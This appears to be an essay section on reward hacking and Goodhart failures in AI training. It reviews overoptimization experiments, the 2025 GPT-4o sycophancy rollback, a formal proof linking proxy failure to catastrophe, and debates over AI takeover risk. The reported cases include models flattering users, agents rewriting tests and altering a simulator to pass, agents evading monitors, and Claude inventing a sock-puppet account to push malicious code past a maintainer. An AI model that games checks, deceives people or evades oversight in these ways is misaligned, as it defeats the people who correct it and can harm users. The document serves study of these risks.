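
The collapse did not recur in a larger test with about ten billion possible programs. When a weak learned verifier chose the programs, their scores levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference within the noise. With a stronger verifier, scores rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357. The better verifier either removed the decline or postponed it beyond 4,096 candidates.

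### When the ratings are wrong

In all these experiments the gold reward is right by definition. Human ratings aren't. If L is the rating a person would give an answer, the two layers of error that Gao and colleagues distinguish add up to the total:

U − V = (U − L) + (L − V).

More comparisons reduce the first part of the error but not the second. A perfect predictor of ratings would still reward whatever makes people rate an answer too highly. Gao and colleagues call the absence of the second part the main limitation of their study.

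OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a problem of this kind. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism, *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

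The ChatGPT incident looks mostly causal. Helpful answers earn approval, but so does flattery, and a model can flatter more without becoming more helpful. The incident doesn't look extremal, since the people giving the ratings could see exactly what they were rating. Several changes happened at once, though, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery stronger.

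OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user tests did not detect the model's sycophancy, according to The Decoder. A test that relies on quick approval misses the same problems as a reward that relies on it. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

Reddy and Karmakar isolated rater error better in a small experiment on Python problems. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a simple reward model. In one run the reward model never changed. In two others they updated it every 25 steps with new labels for a tenth of the recent answers. The labels came from an AI judge in one of these runs and from running the code in the other. A fourth run used the results of running the code directly as the reward.

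| Reward | Final proxy score | Final score when executed | Best earlier score when executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated with the AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated with execution results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Execution itself | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The two middle runs differ only in who supplied the labels. The judge's labels were wrong by 0.32 on average, and the run trained on them finished 0.11 lower than the other. Each row is a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the last row's run, the proxy and goal were identical, yet the final score was well below the run's best, so proxy failure can't explain the whole decline in the other runs.

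Training a model to convince raters can have good effects as well as bad ones, such as the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Reddy and Karmakar cite work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) in which a model learned to convince a weaker verifier while the verifier was also learning, and the model's reasoning became easier for people to check. A rater whose weakness stays fixed is more vulnerable than one that learns from its mistakes.

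### Telling the mechanisms apart in a training run

The label a paper gives a failure isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because papers define the terms differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines extremal failure as any case where more optimization past some threshold makes the outcome worse, so it counts every such decline as extremal. One of its examples, a coding agent that writes tests that run every line but check nothing, would be causal under Garrabrant's definitions.

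The following tests would work better. They all require trustworthy measurements of the goal for at least a few hundred outputs, taken at several stages of training.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Predict the goal from the proxy score, using a large sample of reference answers | Optimized answers are as good as predicted |
| Causal | Compare trained answers with reference answers that have the same proxy score | Trained answers are worse, even on familiar kinds of text |
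| Extremal | Retrain the reward model on labels for optimized answers, or on as many labels for reference answers | Labels for optimized answers help much more |
| Rater error | Have experts recheck the answers with more time, tools or later results | Answers that won quick approval lose |
| Adversarial | Change what the model knows about the scoring, but not the task | The model changes its behaviour to suit the scorer |

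Gao and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the causal test, because best-of-n selects among answers while reinforcement learning changes how the model produces them. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward, as expected if part of its score gain came from changes that didn't improve the answers. But its gold reward later peaked higher than best-of-n's, which causal failure doesn't explain. The test also stops working once trained answers score higher than any reference answer. Developers then have to edit answers directly, as with the padded copies used to detect a preference for length.

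For the extremal test, Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final gold reward should rise by βd log k if developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage. The loss in the α term should remain. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages.

Reddy and Karmakar's evidence on fresh labels is mixed. In their small program domain, 150 labels for programs the verifier had selected improved it more than 1,500 labels for random programs. In the larger domain, 300 labels for selected programs improved it more than 3,000 for random ones. But with real Python code, 720 labels for selected programs did no better than 720 for random ones. The verifier there was very weak, and Reddy and Karmakar could not establish why the advantage disappeared.

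Another test is to penalize unfamiliar answers and see whether the decline goes away. *From Curiosity to Caution* trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward. On school-level maths problems with 512 candidates, the reward model alone chose correct answers 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3%. With the penalty, it did so 81.1% of the time.

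This fits an extremal explanation, but choosing by familiarity alone gave 80.3%. Familiar answers tended to be correct and in the right format, so the penalty may have helped by adding information about quality. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model alone fell to 1.7%, familiarity alone reached 22.1%, and the two together reached only 11.0%.

Automatic warning signals have performed poorly so far. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token limit. Responses reached the limit before the final line, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

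They tracked the correlation between reward and correctness during training. It stayed near zero, so an alarm triggered by a collapse in this correlation would never have gone off. Their other signal measures how far the proxy's gain exceeds the gain expected from the first tenth of training. It rose, but it relies on the proxy working properly at the start. Reddy and Karmakar's alarm, based on the reward model's average error on checked answers, also failed. Its correlation with the size of the overestimate was only 0.06. Counting how many answers were complete would have revealed the legal model's problem at once.

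### Low pressure, high pressure and capable agents

At low pressure, when developers only select among answers, regressional failure probably causes most of the loss. The gold reward rises almost in proportion to d, but by less than it would with a better reward model. Training can add causal failure from the first step if the model can easily change a feature that the scorer rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23% to 80% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at finding defects. Wahi points out that an exploit may lie close to the starting point, so staying near the reference policy doesn't by itself make a method safe.

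At high pressure, extremal failure is the best explanation for most of the decline, though the evidence can't fully separate it from errors that depend on the goal in familiar cases. The decline isn't universal, since it did not appear with the stronger verifier in Reddy and Karmakar's larger test. Extremal failure is also the easiest of these failures to limit, because developers who measure the goal independently can stop optimizing near the peak or collect new labels.

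Rater error may therefore matter more than these curves indicate. A developer who checks the model against the same kind of ratings used to train it will see no peak, because approval keeps rising. A sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its tests and was released to the public, whereas a model that answered with nonsense probably would have been caught.

There is least evidence about capable agents. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploits escalate with capability. In this account, models first exaggerate surface features such as length, then produce reasoning that only looks valid, then exploit the evaluator's biases, and finally tamper with the tests or logs it relies on. An agent that rewrites a test can go from failure to full marks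 in one step, so a smooth curve fitted to earlier results would not predict the jump.

Tampering of this kind is causal Goodhart, and it becomes adversarial if the agent pursues the score or some other aim of its own. Causal failure already occurs in coding agents, but there is much less evidence of adversarial failure against learned rewards. When Reddy and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code that a judge would accept, most of the code was correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily a more capable model could fool the judge.

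## From proxy failure to catastrophe: the argument and its premises

Most proxy failures caught in AI models so far have done little harm. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering chatbot after three days, and a coding agent that fakes a test result mainly wastes its user's time. But *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, argues that AI systems that far surpass people are very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building them with anything like current methods is human extinction.

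There is more than one way to reach that conclusion. In her outline of the case, Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, includes the worry that a system could end up with the wrong goals even if developers had found the right ones. The version that relies on proxy failure has five premises:

1. Every objective that developers can specify is a proxy. This requires only some error between proxy and goal, which is all that regressional Goodhart needs.
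2. Capable AI systems will optimize the proxy hard. None of the four mechanisms supports this. It depends on what developers build and how people use it.
3. Under that much pressure, the proxy and the goal come apart. Noise is enough if this means only that the proxy overstates the goal. If it means that the goal gets worse, the argument needs causal, extremal or adversarial failure, or errors that favour bad options.
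4. The loss has no acceptable limit. Extremal failure can have this result if something the proxy omits can fall far enough, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. So can causal failure, if raising the proxy keeps lowering the goal, and adversarial failure, if the agent can reach enough of what people value.
5. Nobody corrects the problem in time. An agent that hides its aims or resists correction could bring this about. Without one, the damage must be too fast to stop or impossible to reverse.

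People easily confuse evidence for one premise with evidence for the whole argument. For example, every proxy is noisy, but independent noise can at most cancel the gain from optimizing, so it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Acting blindly and optimizing blindly

Marklund and colleagues give the strongest formal version of the argument. In their model, a designer gives an agent a reward function U, which is a proxy for the true reward, the goal V. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward. Each policy leads to each possible outcome with some probability. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it maintains a company's software. Marklund and colleagues call both rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the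 agent brought it about.

The result is compared with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average an agent can achieve without any information about the environment or the goal. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The *primordial value* is the best average an agent can achieve if it understands the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the goal. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective, which would probably leave the world worth almost nothing to people.

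Choosing a plan at random can work out better than skillfully optimizing an arbitrary objective. Suppose 990 of 1,000 possible plans leave the robot on the floor, which is worth 0.6, and each of the other ten rearranges the world in a different way, which is worth 0. A random plan is worth 0.59 on average. An optimizer with an arbitrary objective chooses among only 11 outcomes, each equally likely to score highest, so it averages 0.6/11, or about 0.05.

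The scores in this example are unrelated to the outcomes' true values. But the earlier proof that independent noise does no harm on average doesn't apply, because the 990 harmless plans all share one error, while each destructive outcome has its own chance of a high score.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold. The threshold can be anywhere from slightly above the primordial value to the contemporary value, so a catastrophic agent is always worse than a useless one. An agent that set out to minimize the true reward would usually do more damage than a catastrophic one.

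They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

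### Four billion bits

The main theorem gives the least information about the goal that a proxy must contain if maximizing it is to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) · [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

Here t is the threshold for catastrophe, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

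With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the expression in brackets is 4.48 − 0.50, or 3.98 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 3.98 billion bits about the goal.

A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is good, with a value of 1, and the rest are worth 0. Suppose also that the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy value. For this outcome to be good half the time, the proxy must contain about 4 bits of information about the group, and for it to be good every time, about 10. The designer doesn't know in advance which group will be attainable, and in this model nothing can be learned about one group from information about the others. The proxy therefore needs about 4 bits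 for each of the billion groups.

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the result, because the total is inversely proportional to a. Reducing b from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the bracketed term from about 4 bits to 9.

| Attainability | Information needed | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
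| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | 500 gigabytes |

### Is that out of reach?

Half a gigabyte fits on any phone, but the designer has to fill it with information about what people want. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so filling half a gigabyte, or 4 billion bits, would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on 90,000 comparisons. At ten cents each, 4 billion comparisons would cost $400 million, which a large company could afford.

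Besides comparisons, training text could provide information about human preferences. If a training set of ten trillion words contained a thousandth of a bit of this information per word, it would contain 10 billion bits. But the theorem gives only a minimum, and a proxy with that much information could still be unsafe if it were the wrong information.

Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement is far larger, because a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and a designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable. But the formula counts only the bits needed to identify a good outcome, which depends on how rare good outcomes are. If one outcome in 1,000 is good, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at t = 0.5, b would have to be about one in 2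 to the power of 16 trillion. Good outcomes might be that rare among all possible histories, but the paper doesn't show that they are.

So the theorem shows that a safe objective could require a great deal of information, but it doesn't show that this much information is impossible to obtain, which depends on quantities nobody has measured.

### Independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a blackout in Toronto is bad learns nothing about a blackout in Montreal. Real reward models generalize, though imperfectly.

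A second theorem allows for some generalization. It groups similar outcomes, gives every outcome in a group the same value, and uses the attainability of groups instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, which would make a group no easier to reach than any one of its members.

The requirement depends heavily on this step. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given group, and the requirement falls from 4 billion bits to about 4,000. The true requirement is probably somewhere in between, because a power station burning down rules out many good outcomes at once, but people can usually get what they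 want in more than one way.

The bound also becomes weak if just one group is easy to reach. An agent might almost always be able to switch itself off and leave people to carry on as before. If it could do this at least half the time, and all such histories counted as one group, the theorem would require at most 8 bits, so it would no longer rule out a simple safe objective. However, an objective that rewarded only switching off would be useless.

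### A fixed objective

In the model, the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can do better by updating it. People can give feedback as they watch the agent act, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The agent may also learn what people want from the environment itself. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the goal is independent of which outcomes are attainable. But people have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, so an agent that studies the world should learn something about their preferences.

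The paper also says that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically patch a reward function once they find a particular failure. Some cases are more worrying, such as the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI agents, the subject of Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list and exclude in advance, though they do not claim that any single bad outcome is inevitable.

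Patching works well if people survive each failure and recognise it. On the video platform from the earlier example, suppose people check users' well-being every three months and can undo any damage they find. If the system adds one unit of watch time a month, then by the first check watch time has risen from 1 to 4 and the goal has fallen from 1.38 to 0.94. If a faster system adds 13 units before that check, the goal has fallen to −1,022. The proxy and the checks are the same, so how much correction helps depends on how far the system can move between checks.

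### Full maximization

The agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the best of all possible policies for its proxy, which actual AI models don't do. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave that question to future work.

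Grace thinks real systems could be far from maximizers. A thermostat pushes a room toward a temperature, but it doesn't acquire resources to heat the room better. Perfect maximization takes too much calculation for any physical system, so the question is how close AI systems will come. Economic pressure may not favour the strongest maximizers. If they tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers should prefer systems that do most of what they want with fewer side effects. She admits that customers may still choose more maximization than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

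Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent now starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit then gives an average goal value above the contemporary value at some level of optimization pressure.

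The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. As optimization pressure first rises from zero, the average true reward increases at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. The only condition is that the starting policies differ in true reward.

This supports the idea that moderate capability can be both safe and useful. But the theorem doesn't establish where a developer should stop or how large the gain is, and the gain could be tiny. The earlier bounds on distance from a reference policy give more specific guarantees, but they need extra assumptions about the error or the reference policy.

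### Rewarding only outcomes

A developer can also judge actions directly. The coding agent's reward could include a penalty for altering the simulator, whatever happened to the grid. Training the system to imitate human actions goes further, since it then has little reason to look for strange ways to score highly. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological, and their theorem doesn't cover them. But they point out that much of the promise of superintelligence comes from doing things people don't know how to do. A developer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for curing it, but can't demonstrate each step.

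Rules about actions are proxies too, because someone has to detect violations. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if an agent still gains from breaking a rule after the expected penalty, more training can make it better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe.

### How small an error is small enough?

Grace doubts that an imperfect match between an AI system's values and ours must lead to disaster. People already differ in their values, and most of us don't think a future shaped by someone else's values would be as bad as extinction. If an AI system's values fell within the human range, its rule might be no worse in expectation than rule by other people. Developers therefore need to get the system's values close enough to ours, but nobody knows how close that is.

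Grace also questions the claim that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, defended that claim by imagining a system that had every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this is like calling faces fragile because they look wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs of faces almost never does. It makes small errors all over the face, and those may not matter much.

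To test this on the video platform, suppose the proxy has the same formula as the goal, (1 − 2^−x) + (1 − 2^−y), except that it gives well-being too little weight, and the system fully maximizes the proxy.

| Weight on well-being | Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 1.92 | 1.499 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 0.001 | 6.98 | −2.98 | −5.9 |
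| 0 | rises without limit | falls without limit | falls without limit |

This supports Grace. Even when the system maximizes as hard as it can, a weight that is 10% too low barely reduces the goal value, and half the correct weight reduces it by only 2%. The losses are small because, near the best state, a small shift in resources gains about as much value from one attribute as it loses from the other.

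The result depends on the error being small everywhere. Cross and colleagues' railway agent was badly wrong about only one outcome, the crash, and that was enough to cause disaster. Grace mentions that she once saw a generated face made of neon green goo. This failure hardly matters if a network produces one random face at a time. But a system that searched for the highest-scoring image would choose the goo every time if the scorer overrated it. A low average error is therefore enough for a system that produces typical outcomes, but a maximizer also needs a low error on the outcomes it might choose.

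AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, also presents a counterargument. Classical utilitarians care about both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and even read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty one. In the table's terms, negative utilitarians give happiness a weight of zero, so this isn't the kind of small error Grace has in mind. But the example shows that an omission can be hard to notice in ordinary life, where the two groups behave similarly.

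Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace makes an important exception to her optimism, which is that training might produce a system that hides its aims, and those aims could be almost anything. Her case for small errors therefore covers extremal failure much better than adversarial failure.

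### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In November 2026, he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

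Christiano's concern begins with training on a proxy. Developers train models to get high scores, which is different from training them to help, and the models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example, the UK AI Security Institute test described earlier. Claude posted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, Claude invented a second user to argue that the code was acceptable.

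This is good evidence that a current model will deceive people who obstruct its task. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because testers had given the model its task and people discovered what it had done. The incident does show why correction could become harder, since the maintainer was the person who would normally have rejected the code.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano agrees with the optimists that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice trouble and respond.

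*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports two further reasons for doubt. Models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a patch may appear to work when it doesn't. Companies and governments may also keep going after they see a problem, because they expect a rival to continue if they stop. Christiano wants developers to stop training larger and smarter models until they have a reliable way to slow down later.

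Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, and they depend much more on speed, secrecy and competition than on any theorem about proxies. Someone could accept all of Marklund and colleagues' mathematics and still expect people to correct each failure in time, or reject it and still share Christiano's fear.

Other researchers disagree about how much time there will be. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They also disagree about how much it matters that current AI models generally seem pretty nice.
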